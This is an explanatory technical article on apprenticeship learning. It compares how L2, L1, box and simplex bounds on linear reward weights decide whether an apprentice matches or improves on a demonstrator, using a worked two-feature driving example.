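# Bounding the reward weights in apprenticeship learning: the L2 ball, the nonnegative simplex, and whether the apprentice can beat the demonstrator

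## Features, demonstrations and why the reward weights need a bound

Apprenticeship learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from recordings of another agent doing the same task. The program also has a model of the environment and a list of properties that good performance may depend on. For driving, these might be speed, distance to the next car and contact with other cars. The goal is to act at least as well as the recorded agent, by a standard that nobody has written down.

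Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the framework on which the later literature builds. Reinforcement learning, the usual method for training an agent with numerical rewards, requires someone to supply the reward function, and engineers often adjust it by hand until the agent behaves as they want. Abbeel and Ng remark that they can drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well. It is much easier to list the things that matter in driving than to decide how much weight each should get.

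Behaviour cloning copies a demonstrator's actions, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward behind them. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, illustrate the difference with a robot that must cross a city quickly. A cloned policy repeats the demonstrated turn at a given junction, but has no example to copy at a junction the demonstrator never passed. An inferred reward might favour high speed limits and few stop signs, and the robot can use it to plan anywhere. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a remote-controlled helicopter as a well-known early application, in which researchers learned an expert operator's preferences over 24 features and used them to train advanced manoeuvres. Apprenticeship learning in Abbeel and Ng's sense also uses inverse reinforcement learning, but its guarantee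 covers only behaviour, and the reward it finds may not be the true one.

The papers call the observed agent the expert. Abbeel and Ng assume only that it is trying to do well, perhaps without succeeding, so "demonstrator" is the safer word. The apprentice is the policy the algorithm returns. The reward weights, one for each property, are unknown, and someone has to decide which weights count as possible before any algorithm can run. That choice affects the apprentice's objective and, in some cases, whether it can do better than the demonstrator.

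### States, policies and features

A Markov decision process (MDP) models step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor and a reward function. Apprenticeship learning uses this model without the reward function.

A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state. Even a small problem with ten states and three actions has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, deterministic policies.

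The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later steps count for less. The step at time t, counting from t = 0, has weight γᵗ. With γ = 0.8, the first four weights are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512, and the weights of all steps sum to 1/(1 − γ) = 5.

A feature is a known numerical property of a state, and φ(s) denotes the list of all k feature values in state s. If the speed feature is 1, then 0, then 1, and 0 ever after, its discounted sum is 1 + 0 + 0.64 = 1.64. Chance may produce a different run next time, so one takes the average over all runs that the policy could produce. Doing this for each feature yields the vector of feature expectations:

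μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The term "feature expectations" is still used, although Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, concede that it is somewhat misleading because it is short for "expected, cumulative, discounted feature values".

The central assumption is that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of the features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where the dot means: multiply entry by entry and add. The vector w holds the reward weights. The value of a policy is its expected discounted sum of rewards, and since w is the same at every step it can move outside the expectation:

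V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

For any given w, a policy's value depends only on its k feature expectations. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value under every w, even if they behave differently.

How much the linear form assumes depends on the features. Abbeel and Ng note that with a separate feature for every state-action pair, the form can represent any reward function. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, treat the number of features, k, as a measure of how much the designer knows under their assumption of nonnegative weights. With k = 1, the reward is known and the problem is an ordinary MDP. With one indicator feature per state-action pair, the designer knows essentially nothing about which policies are better. If a weighted sum of the features can only approximate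 the true reward, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest approximation error.

### A small driving problem

Consider a highway with a single state, where at every step the driver picks one of five driving styles. The two features are speed and safety, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ = 0.8, so a feature that keeps the value x for ever has expectation 5x. (The features here depend on the action taken. Abbeel and Ng note that this causes no extra difficulty.)

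| Policy | Style at every step | Speed, safety per step | Feature expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | fast, little care | 0.8, 0.2 | (4, 1) |
| B | slow, very careful | 0.2, 0.8 | (1, 4) |
| C | fairly fast, fairly careful | 0.6, 0.6 | (3, 3) |
| D | at a standstill in a live lane | 0, 0 | (0, 0) |
| F | fast, no care | 0.8, 0 | (4, 0) |

The letter E is missing because it marks the demonstrator, whose feature expectations are μ_E. The apprentice learns separately from two demonstrators, a mediocre one with μ_E = (2, 2) and a fast one with μ_E = (4, 0.5). Syed and Schapire used similar demonstrators in their driving simulator, a "fast" expert indifferent to collisions and a "bad" one who drove slowly and tried to hit things.

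In practice, one estimates μ_E by recording several runs, computing the discounted sum of each feature in each run, and averaging these sums across runs. Here both vectors are exact.

### What mixtures can reach

A mixed policy picks one of several policies at random at the start and follows it throughout. Its feature expectations are the average of those policies' feature expectations, weighted by the probability of picking each one. Tossing a fair coin between A and B gives ½(4, 1) + ½(1, 4) = (2.5, 2.5), although no single drive looks like that, because half are fast with little care and half are slow and very careful. A designer who needs every run to be acceptable therefore can't rely on the average alone.

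By varying the probabilities one can reach every weighted average of the five points, which is to say their convex hull, the region that a rubber band around them would enclose. In general there are finitely many deterministic policies, so the region is a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. In the driving problem it is a pentagon with corners D, F, A, C and B, in that order. Writing x for the speed expectation and y for the safety expectation, the pentagon consists of the points that satisfy

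y ≥ 0, x ≤ 4, 2x + y ≤ 9, x + 2y ≤ 9, y ≤ 4x.

Both demonstrators lie in this region. The point (2, 2) is ⅔C + ⅓D, which represents someone who drives sensibly two thirds of the time and blocks the lane the rest of the time. It satisfies all five inequalities strictly, so it is in the interior. The fast demonstrator's point, (4, 0.5), is ½A + ½F. It lies on the right-hand edge, where x = 4, so no policy has a higher speed expectation.

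A policy that randomises afresh at every step cannot reach points outside the hull, and the tools to show this come from Syed and colleagues. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. These numbers are nonnegative and obey a balance condition: the discounted visits to a state equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow in from all states, including itself. Conversely, any numbers that satisfy these conditions are the occupancy measure of some policy. The conditions are all linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a polytope. Feature expectations are linear in the occupancy measure, so they form a polytope too. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that, for the closely related distributions over states, every corner corresponds to a deterministic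 policy.

The same argument turns any mixed policy into an ordinary one with the same value. We average the occupancy measures and, in each state, pick actions in proportion to the averaged counts. Averaging the action probabilities directly is generally wrong because the component policies visit a given state at different rates. With only one state, the two methods agree, and the initial coin toss between A and B becomes a coin toss at every step.

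### The task as a worst case

The apprentice should do at least as well as the demonstrator, meaning V(π) ≥ V(π_E) under the true weights w. But w is unknown, and whether the apprentice meets this goal can depend on it. The mediocre demonstrator has value 2 whether only speed counts, w = (1, 0), or only safety counts, w = (0, 1), while A has value 4 in the first case and 1 in the second.

The way out is to require good performance for every weight vector that the designer considers possible. Call the set of these vectors W, the weight set. The objective is then

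max over π of min over w in W of w·(μ(π) − μ_E).

For a given policy π, the difference μ(π) − μ_E lists its feature margins, which are how far it exceeds or falls short of the demonstrator on each feature. For A against the mediocre demonstrator, the margins are 2 and −1. The inner minimum finds the weights in W that minimize the weighted sum of these margins. This minimum is the advantage over the demonstrator that the policy guarantees for any true weights in W. If it is negative, the policy may do worse than the demonstrator. The outer maximum selects the policy with the best guarantee. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, state the objective in this form for any convex set W. Syed and Schapire treat it as a game between a player who picks the policy and one who picks the weights, and they call its optimal value the game value, v*.

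The game value is never negative. The demonstrator's feature expectations lie in the polytope, so some policy reproduces them exactly, and all of that policy's margins are zero.

Syed and Schapire regard the worst case as the appropriate criterion because the weights are unknown. Uncertainty alone does not quite justify that choice, since one could also average over the possible weights. For a fixed belief about w with mean w̄, the average advantage is w̄·(μ(π) − μ_E). The term w̄·μ_E does not depend on the policy, so maximizing the average is an ordinary MDP with known reward weights w̄, and the demonstration affects the solution only if it first changes the belief. In the worst-case objective, μ_E can affect which policy is best, and the designer has to specify only a set of possible weights.

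### Why the set needs a limit

Suppose W contained weight vectors of any size. Doubling w doubles the value of every policy, which doubles every gap between policies but leaves their ranking unchanged. The gap between A and the mediocre demonstrator is −1 under w = (0, 1), −2 under (0, 2), and −1000 under (0, 1000). All three vectors represent the same preference, that only safety matters.

The inner minimisation is therefore unbounded below. For any policy whose margins are not all zero, weights that point the opposite way can be made arbitrarily long, which drives the gap towards minus infinity. A policy that misses the demonstrator's feature expectations by a thousandth would score exactly as badly as one that misses them by a lot. Only a policy that matches them exactly would avoid this, and there may be no such policy because, as Zahavy and colleagues observe, an estimate of μ_E from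 a finite number of runs can fall outside the polytope.

A bound also gives meaning to the tolerance in the guarantees. Abbeel and Ng guarantee an apprentice whose value is within ε of the demonstrator's. Whether a loss of 0.1 is significant depends on how large rewards can be, and they fix the scale by keeping every reward between −1 and 1.

Zahavy and colleagues note that limiting the length of w loses no generality, because rescaling the reward does not change the resulting policy. This holds as long as the set of allowed weights still contains every direction. A set that excludes some directions, such as all those with a negative entry, rules out real preferences that rescaling cannot recover.

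Zero weights pose a separate problem. If w = 0, every policy has value 0, so every policy is optimal and the reward is consistent with any behaviour. Arora and Doshi trace this observation to Ng and Russell, who noted in 2000 that many rewards, including the all-zero one, can explain the same demonstrations. An upper limit on the size of w does not exclude the zero vector, so one has to fix the size instead. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026), on learning rewards from pairwise preferences, fixes the length at exactly 1, which places the weights on the surface of a sphere and leaves one fewer degree of freedom than there are features. In the max-min objective, the gap is 0 for every policy when w = 0, so the inner minimum can never be positive if the weight set contains zero.

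### Norms, the ball and the simplex

A norm is a measure of the size of a vector, and three of them occur in this literature. For two weights they are:

- L1 norm: ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + |w₂|
- L2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean length: ‖w‖₂ = √(w₁² + w₂²)
- L∞ norm: ‖w‖∞ = the larger of |w₁| and |w₂|

The vector (0.6, −0.8) has L1 norm 1.4, L2 norm 1 and L∞ norm 0.8.

Each norm has a unit ball, the set of all vectors of size at most 1. With the speed weight on the horizontal axis and the safety weight on the vertical axis, the L1 ball is a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The L2 ball is a disc of radius 1. The L∞ ball is a square with corners at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) uses the L∞ ball for linear rewards. The diamond fits inside the disc, and the disc fits inside the square. All three are symmetric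 around zero, so each contains the negative of every weight vector in it.

A designer who doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad needs that symmetry, because it lets the feature's weight be positive or negative. When Abbeel and Ng demonstrated a "nasty" driving style to their algorithm, hitting as many cars as possible, the policy they selected came from a reward with a weight of 0.234 on collisions. For the "nice" style, the weight was −0.077.

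The simplex is the set of weight vectors with nonnegative entries that add up to 1. With two features it is the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which is the upper right edge of the diamond, and with three it is a triangle. The weights are shares of the total, so (0.7, 0.3) puts 70 per cent of the weight on speed. The simplex excludes the zero vector. It also excludes negative weights, which assumes that more of a feature is never worse, other things equal. This assumption keeps a quarter of all directions with two features, and only one of the 1,024 sign patterns with ten.

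Abbeel and Ng introduced the L2 ball in 2004, and Syed and Schapire introduced the simplex in 2007. The 2026 textbook by Gammelli and colleagues still teaches the L2 version, in which the apprentice's feature expectations should match the demonstrator's. Researchers use both. Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, name the two sets as the usual choices. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) uses the L2 ball, while *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) describes the assumption behind the simplex as the typical one.

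Abbeel and Ng's theory assumes that the true weights have L1 norm at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1 when the features lie between 0 and 1, but their algorithm searches the L2 ball. Syed and Schapire give the L1 version when they summarise the earlier work. Gammelli and colleagues put the L2 norm into the assumption itself and say this is to keep rewards within 1, but the L2 bound does not guarantee that. For example, the weights (0.7, 0.7) have L2 norm 0.99, yet a state with both features at 1 has reward 1.4. The mismatch does not weaken Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, because the L2 ball contains the L1 ball, including the simplex on its boundary, so whatever holds for every weight vector in the L2 ball also holds in those smaller sets. A guarantee that covers only the simplex need not hold in the rest of the L2 ball.

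## What each weight set makes the apprentice aim for

Let d = μ(π) − μ_E be the vector of feature margins. For the usual weight sets W, the inner minimum of the max-min objective, min_{w∈W} w·d, has a closed form in d. This gives each policy a score that doesn't depend on the unknown weights, and the apprentice is the policy with the highest score.

The test case is policy A, which is fast but takes little care. Its margins over the mediocre demonstrator at (2, 2) are d = (2, −1), so it gains 2 in speed and loses 1 in safety.

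### With a ball, the score is minus a distance

In the L2 ball, w has length at most 1, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives w·d ≥ −‖w‖₂‖d‖₂ ≥ −‖d‖₂. The vector w = −d/‖d‖₂, which has length 1 and points in the opposite direction to the margins, reaches this bound. For A this vector is (−0.89, 0.45), which favours slow and careful driving, and the score is −√5, or about −2.24.

The best policy is therefore the one whose feature expectations are closest to the demonstrator's in Euclidean distance. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, derive this result for costs, where less is better and the signs flip, and they interpret Abbeel and Ng's feature matching as minimizing this distance. Shani and colleagues derive it by substituting the worst-case weights, which are the mismatch divided by its length, into the objective. In Zahavy and colleagues'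 geometric version, the apprentice's feature expectations are the projection of μ_E onto the polytope, which is the point in the polytope nearest to μ_E.

In the L1 ball, the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. The worst-case weights are all on the feature with the largest absolute margin, with the sign that counts against the apprentice, so the score is −‖d‖∞. For A, the weights are (−1, 0) and the score is −2.

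The L∞ ball is also called the box, because each weight can take any value between −1 and 1 regardless of the others. The worst case therefore sets every weight to 1 or −1, whichever has the opposite sign to its margin. The score is minus the sum of the absolute margins, −‖d‖₁. For A, the weights are (−1, 1) and the score is −3.

So one norm limits the weights, and its dual norm measures the mismatch d. The dual norm of d is the largest value of w·d when w has norm at most 1. Since the balls are symmetric, the smallest value is the negative of the largest. Lecture slides for Stanford's optimization course CME 307 state that the L1 and L∞ norms are dual to each other and that the L2 norm is its own dual. The definition implies that w·d is at most the norm of w times the dual norm of d, which Pressbooks' *Dual norm* describes as a generalized Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

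Duality also shows that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is stricter than their assumption about the true weights requires. They assume ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1, for which the tightest bound on the loss is ‖d‖∞, but they stop only when ‖d‖₂ is small. Suppose there are 100 features and the apprentice is 0.1 below the demonstrator on each. Under any true weights with L1 norm at most 1, it loses at most 0.1. But the Euclidean mismatch is √(100 × 0.01) = 1, so with a tolerance of 0.1 the algorithm would keep iterating even though the loss is already within tolerance.

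The box is common in imitation work that doesn't use a short list of features. *On Imitation in Mean-field Games* (2023) writes the L1 distance between two probability distributions as the largest difference in expected value over all functions with values between −1 and 1. If we read the function as a reward, this is a box with one weight for every state-action pair, and the apprentice has to match how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) uses the same identity for adversarial imitation, in which one part of the algorithm looks for rewards that separate the apprentice from the demonstrator while the other improves the policy. The identity helps to prove that the algorithm gets close to the smallest total L1 distance that any policy could achieve.

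### On the simplex, only the smallest margin counts

When the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, w·d is a weighted average of the margins. It is never below the smallest margin, and it equals that margin when all the weight is on it. The score is therefore the smallest margin, as Syed and colleagues note. For A, the score is −1, with all the weight on safety.

This makes the simplex easy to compute with. A linear function on a shape with flat sides always has a minimum at a corner, so checking the corners is enough. The simplex has k corners, the L1 ball has 2k and the box has 2ᵏ. The L2 ball is round, and Ho and colleagues point out that its worst case does not reduce to checking a finite list of points.

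The smallest entry of d can be positive, which is more important for the apprentice. Policy C, fairly fast and fairly careful, has margins (1, 1) and scores 1 on the simplex but −1.41 on the L2 ball. The mixture ⅓C + ⅔D has feature expectations (1, 1), so it is worse than the demonstrator on both features. It also scores −1.41 on the L2 ball, because that score depends only on the distance from the demonstrator and not on whether the policy is better or worse.

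The highest score a policy can reach is the game value, v*. Syed and Schapire define it for the simplex, but the same definition works for the other sets. A policy that attains it satisfies V(π) ≥ V(π_E) + v* whenever the true weights lie in W, and Syed and colleagues regard the v* term as a kind of insurance against bad demonstrators. The name comes from zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value stays the same if the minimum and maximum are swapped, so that the opponent fixes the weights before the apprentice picks a policy. One half of this equality is useful for calculations by hand, since it makes the best advantage achievable under any single w in W an upper bound on v*.

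### Separating the norm from the sign

The simplex differs from the L2 ball in its norm, its ban on negative weights and its exclusion of the zero vector. Changing these one at a time shows which of them lets the score become positive. Changing only the norm does not, since the L1 ball gives a score of −‖d‖∞, which is never positive. The short derivations for the remaining cases are not taken from the apprenticeship papers.

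A designer can also keep the L2 ball but allow only nonnegative weights. This is natural when the designer already knows whether each term should be high or low. For example, Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008), in *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, learned how a robotic car should trade off several costs, and a cost is by definition something to keep low.

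With nonnegative weights, a positive margin can only raise w·d, so its weight is 0 in the worst case. The earlier L2 argument then applies to the features with negative margins. The score is therefore −‖d⁻‖₂, where d⁻ is d with its positive entries replaced by 0. For A, d⁻ = (0, −1), so the score is −1.

A known result on cones leads to the same formula. A convex cone is a set closed under addition and under multiplication by nonnegative numbers, such as the set of vectors with no negative entry. The polar cone of a convex cone contains every vector whose dot product with each member of the cone is zero or negative. In this case, it is the set of vectors with no positive entry. Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, state that the Euclidean distance from a point x to a convex cone equals the largest value of θ·x over vectors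 θ in the polar cone with length at most 1. Setting x = d and θ = −w turns this maximum into the minimum above with its sign reversed. The score is therefore minus the distance from d to the region where the apprentice is at least as good as the demonstrator on every feature.

Inside that region the distance is zero everywhere, so C scores 0, and so does a policy that only reproduces the demonstrator. The score neither penalizes nor rewards improvement. Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, use the cone result for this kind of aim. They look for a mixed policy whose expected discounted measurements fall anywhere inside a target set. To maximize one measurement as well, they suggest a binary search over the values it could reach. The same method would work here. One checks whether some policy beats the demonstrator by at least t on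 every feature, and raises t until no policy does. The largest t that some policy achieves is the game value on the simplex.

Now add the condition that the weights sum to at least 1, which removes zero from the set. Suppose first that no entry of d is negative, and let m be the smallest entry. Then

w·d ≥ m × (sum of the weights) ≥ m.

Putting a weight of 1 on the feature with margin m satisfies all the conditions and gives m, so the score is the smallest entry of d, as on the simplex.

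If some entry is negative, the score stays at −‖d⁻‖₂ under the new condition. The previous worst-case weights were the absolute values of d⁻, scaled to length 1. They already sum to at least 1, because the sum of nonnegative weights is at least their Euclidean length.

The condition on the sum excludes zero while keeping the set convex. Fixing the length at exactly 1 is a more obvious way to exclude zero, but the resulting piece of a sphere is not convex. The smallest convex set containing this piece is the set of nonnegative weights with length at most 1 and sum at least 1. With two features, this is the region between the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the arc of the unit circle above it.

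The same steps work for the other norms. With the L1 norm, the sum must be at most 1 and at least 1, so it is exactly 1, which gives the simplex.

| Limit on the weights | Any signs | Nonnegative | Nonnegative, sum at least 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm at most 1 | −‖d‖∞ | −‖d⁻‖∞ | smallest entry of d (the simplex) |
| L2 norm at most 1 | −‖d‖₂ | −‖d⁻‖₂ | smallest entry of d if none is negative, otherwise −‖d⁻‖₂ |
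| L∞ norm at most 1 | −‖d‖₁ | −‖d⁻‖₁ | smallest entry of d if none is negative, otherwise −‖d⁻‖₁ |

The rows differ in how the score adds up shortfalls, and the columns differ in how it treats gains. Gains count as errors in the left column, have no effect in the middle column, and raise the score in the right column, provided that every feature gains.

### Matching, permitting improvement, seeking it

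The columns are instances of three regimes that do not depend on any particular norm.

A symmetric weight set makes the apprentice aim to match the demonstrator. If W contains the negative of each of its members, then for any weights that favour the apprentice, the negated weights favour the demonstrator by the same amount, so the score is never positive. It is zero only if w·d = 0 for every w in W, which requires d = 0 when W contains every direction.

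If ‖d‖₂ ≤ ε, the apprentice's value is at most ε above or below the demonstrator's for every w in the L2 ball. Syed and Schapire object that the apprentice does almost as well as the demonstrator but also almost as badly. The upper limit is a small drawback for a designer who has an excellent demonstrator and doesn't know the signs of the reward weights, but it is a real handicap when the demonstrator is poor.

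One-sided sets, which contain only nonnegative weights, permit improvement on the demonstrator if they include the zero vector. With the zero vector in the set, no policy can score above 0. A policy that is at least as good as the demonstrator on every feature has w·d ≥ 0 for all allowed weights, so it scores exactly 0 and ties for first place with every other such policy.

With a one-sided weight set that excludes zero, the apprentice aims to improve on the demonstrator. If a policy's margins are all positive, w·d is positive for every allowed w, and its minimum is also positive if the set is closed and bounded. That policy then scores higher under the objective than a perfect copy of the demonstrator. Whether such a policy exists depends on the demonstrator and the environment.

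Excluding zero is not enough without the restriction on signs. On the full sphere of weight vectors of length exactly 1, the worst-case vector still points opposite to d, and the score is still −‖d‖₂. A convex set that contains −w whenever it contains w must also contain zero, because zero lies halfway between them.

The regimes also explain a remark in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks* (2020) that its "distance" between policies, defined from a class of possible rewards, is not a true metric in general. It is a metric for some classes. For example, the class of rewards with a fixed limit on how fast they may change yields the Wasserstein-1 distance. In general, minimizing the quantity amounts to looking for a policy that approximately outperforms the demonstrator under every reward in the class. The quantity can therefore be negative, which a true distance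 cannot be, as with the simplex, where the largest shortfall of C against the mediocre demonstrator is −1.

### Doubling the features

Syed and Schapire show how to remove the sign assumption while keeping the simplex. They replace the original features f = (f₁, …, f_k) with the longer list (f, −f, 0), which contains every feature, its negative, and a feature that is always zero. They then look for nonnegative weights that sum to 1 on these 2k + 1 features.

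Suppose the true weights on speed and safety are (0.3, −0.5). On the longer list, these become 0.3 on speed, 0.5 on negated safety and the remaining 0.2 on the zero feature. The same works for any weight vector with L1 norm at most 1, because positive entries go to the original features, negative entries go to the negated copies and the zero feature takes the remainder. Conversely, nonnegative weights on the longer list that sum to 1 reduce to original weights with L1 norm at most 1. The simplex on the doubled features therefore represents exactly the unit L1 ball on the original features.

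The scores agree, since the margins on the longer list are (d, −d, 0), whose smallest entry is −‖d‖∞. The game value drops to zero and, as Syed and Schapire observe, their algorithm then mimics the demonstrator, as Abbeel and Ng's does. Against the mediocre demonstrator, C now has margins (1, 1, −1, −1, 0), so its score is −1 instead of 1, although neither the policy nor the algorithm has changed.

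Syed and colleagues double the features without adding the zero feature. This is enough because any leftover weight cancels when split equally between a feature and its negative. In the example, weights of 0.4 on speed, 0.1 on negative speed and 0.5 on negative safety also give (0.3, −0.5).

Syed and Schapire advise a designer who is unsure how a feature relates to reward to include it with both signs. This loses more than their advice suggests. If the designer doubts only the sign of speed, the features are speed, negative speed and safety, and the margins are (d₁, −d₁, d₂). Since d₁ and −d₁ cannot both be positive, the game value is zero, so the whole guaranteed gain is lost even though the designer is certain about safety. Against the mediocre demonstrator, the best policies are now those with a speed expectation of exactly 2 and a safety expectation anywhere from 2 to 3.5. Adding only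 a constant zero feature has a similar effect. It keeps the assumed signs of the other features but puts the zero reward back into the set, so the score can no longer exceed 0.

### The mediocre demonstrator under every set

Here are the scores against the demonstrator at (2, 2). "L2⁺" is the nonnegative part of the L2 ball, and "L2⁺, sum ≥ 1" is the part of that set where the weights sum to at least 1.

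| Policy | Margins d | L2 ball | L1 ball | Box | L2⁺ | L2⁺, sum ≥ 1 | Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | −2.24 | −2 | −3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | (−1, 2) | −2.24 | −2 | −3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | −1.41 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | (−2, −2) | −2.83 | −2 | −4 | −2.83 | −2.83 | −2 |
| F | (2, −2) | −2.83 | −2 | −4 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| ⅔C + ⅓D | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

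For the L2 ball, the L1 ball and the box, the highest possible score is 0, and only policies at exactly (2, 2) reach it. One of them is ⅔C + ⅓D. Another is 0.4A + 0.4B + 0.2D, which scores the same but produces quite different drives. Two fifths of its drives are fast with little care, two fifths are slow and very careful, and one fifth are at a standstill in a live lane.

Every mixture that matches this demonstrator must include some standstill. The quantity 4x + 3y, where x is the speed expectation and y the safety expectation, is at least 16 for A, B, C and F, but 0 for D and 14 for the demonstrator. For the average to be 14, D must make up at least 1 − 14/16, or one eighth, of the mixture. Matching thus copies a fault that no sensible designer would want, because symmetric weights don't mark it as a fault.

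With L2⁺ the highest score is also 0, but many more policies reach it. They are the policies with x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 2, which fill a four-sided region with corners (2, 2), (3.5, 2), (3, 3) and (2, 3.5). An algorithm may return C or the exact copy of the demonstrator, depending on where it starts and when it stops, so an improvement in one run is no reason to expect one in the next.

With the simplex, the apprentice chooses C, and v* = 1. C scores 1 in the table, and the upper bound from the minimax theorem shows that no policy does better. Under the weights (½, ½), a policy has value (x + y)/2. Adding the pentagon's inequalities 2x + y ≤ 9 and x + 2y ≤ 9 gives x + y ≤ 6, so this value is at most 3. The demonstrator's value is 2, so the advantage is at most 1. It equals 1 only when both inequalities are tight, which happens only at (3, 3). Only C reaches this corner, so the apprentice drives fairly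 fast and fairly carefully every time. Adding the sum condition to L2⁺ gives the same policy and game value.

Syed and Schapire say that when v* is positive, the apprentice to some extent ignores the demonstrator and relies on the prior knowledge encoded in the features. If that knowledge is wrong, the apprentice can do worse than the demonstrator. For example, if speed were harmful, with true weights (−1, 0), C would have value −3 and the demonstrator −2. The ⅔C + ⅓D mixture would still match the demonstrator's value.

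### When the demonstrator is out of reach

For the demonstrator at (2, 2), the three balls lead to the same solutions, and so do the simplex and its L2 counterpart. The choice of norm matters when no policy can match the demonstrator. Suppose faulty sensors make a good driver appear to have feature expectations (4, 2). This point violates 2x + y ≤ 9, so every policy falls short on at least one feature, and the norm determines how the shortfall is distributed.

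| Limit on the weights | Best policy | Feature expectations | Margins | v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm at most 1 | ⅔A + ⅓C | (3.67, 1.67) | (−0.33, −0.33) | −0.33 |
| L2 norm at most 1 | 0.6A + 0.4C | (3.6, 1.8) | (−0.4, −0.2) | −0.45 |
| L∞ norm at most 1 | ½A + ½C | (3.5, 2) | (−0.5, 0) | −0.5 |

On this edge of the pentagon, each unit of speed given up adds two units of safety. With the L1 limit, only the largest shortfall counts, so the best policy makes the two shortfalls equal. With the box, the shortfalls add up, so the best policy gives up half a unit of speed and keeps all the safety. The L2 solution lies between these two. The result in each row is the same whether the weights may have any sign, must be nonnegative, or must also sum to at least 1, so the simplex gives the same policy as the L1 ball here. At (2, 2), by contrast, the sign assumption determined whether the apprentice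 copied the demonstrator or improved on it.

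## Preparing the features: signs, units and the number of demonstrations

Before any algorithm runs, the designer has to choose the features, their signs and units, and the number of demonstrations to record. The simplex apprentice's guaranteed improvement on the demonstrator depends on the signs being right. A matching apprentice doesn't need the signs, but it needs a complete list of features just as much as the simplex apprentice does.

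### Orienting the features

Syed and Schapire's driving simulator is a good example to follow. The collision feature is 0 when the car is touching another car, the off-road feature is 0 when it is on the grass, and each is ½ otherwise. The speed feature is ½, ¾ or 1 for the three possible speeds. Higher values are better for all three features. If the raw data record each collision as a 1, the designer must flip that feature first, or the simplex apprentice will try to collide more often than the demonstrator.

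"More is better" means better with the other listed features held fixed. Fast driving may cause more collisions, but the sign of speed can still be right because collisions are a separate feature. Without that feature, the weight on speed would also have to reflect the crashes, and more speed might well be worse. It is therefore safer to complete the feature list before deciding on any signs.

Some properties can be either too low or too high. The gap to the car ahead, for example, is dangerous when short and holds up traffic when very long. Abbeel and Ng avoided the problem in their simulator by using ten features for the distance to the nearest car in the lane, in steps of one car length, and five for the car's position across the road. If the weights can be positive or negative, these features can express any preference among lanes.

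On the simplex, however, this encoding rules out a guaranteed gain. The car is always in exactly one of the five positions, so those five features sum to 1 at every step, and their expectations sum to 1/(1 − γ) for every policy. A policy that gains on one position must therefore lose on another, so the smallest margin can't be positive and the game value is zero. If the designer knows that a longer gap is never worse, cumulative features such as "at least one car length away" and "at least two" are a better choice. Nonnegative weights on these can describe any reward that never falls as the gap grows.

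If a feature's sign is unknown, the designer adds a negated copy of the feature. Even one such pair brings the game value down to zero, as the doubling argument showed, so the designer should add a copy only when the sign is really in doubt.

### When a sign is wrong

Suppose the designer of the small driving problem measured safety by the gap to the car ahead, but long gaps do more harm than good, so the true weights on speed and "safety" are (0.2, −0.8). The simplex apprentice is still C, at (3, 3), and its value is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.8. The mediocre demonstrator at (2, 2) and a matching apprentice both have value −1.2, so the simplex apprentice does worse than either by 0.6.

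A wrong sign is not always harmful. C's margins are both 1, so under true weights (1 − a, −a) its advantage over the demonstrator is 1 − 2a, which is positive as long as the misjudged feature has less than half the total weight.

Adding a negated copy of the safety feature would have prevented the loss. The best policies would then have a safety expectation of exactly 2 and a speed expectation between 2 and 3.5. Under the true weights, their values lie between −1.2 and −0.9, so none is worse than the demonstrator.

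### When a feature is missing

Matching protects against wrong signs, but not against a feature that is missing from the list.

Suppose passengers also care about comfort. Comfort is 1 per step for C and D and 0 for the other styles, in which the driver brakes hard and often. The demonstrator at (2, 2) drives as ⅔C + ⅓D and has a comfort expectation of 5. The mixture 0.4A + 0.4B + 0.2D matches the demonstrator's speed and safety expectations exactly, but its comfort expectation is only 1. If the true weights on speed, safety and comfort are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), the demonstrator has value 3.8 and the mixture has value 1.4. More demonstrations would not help, since nobody recorded comfort.

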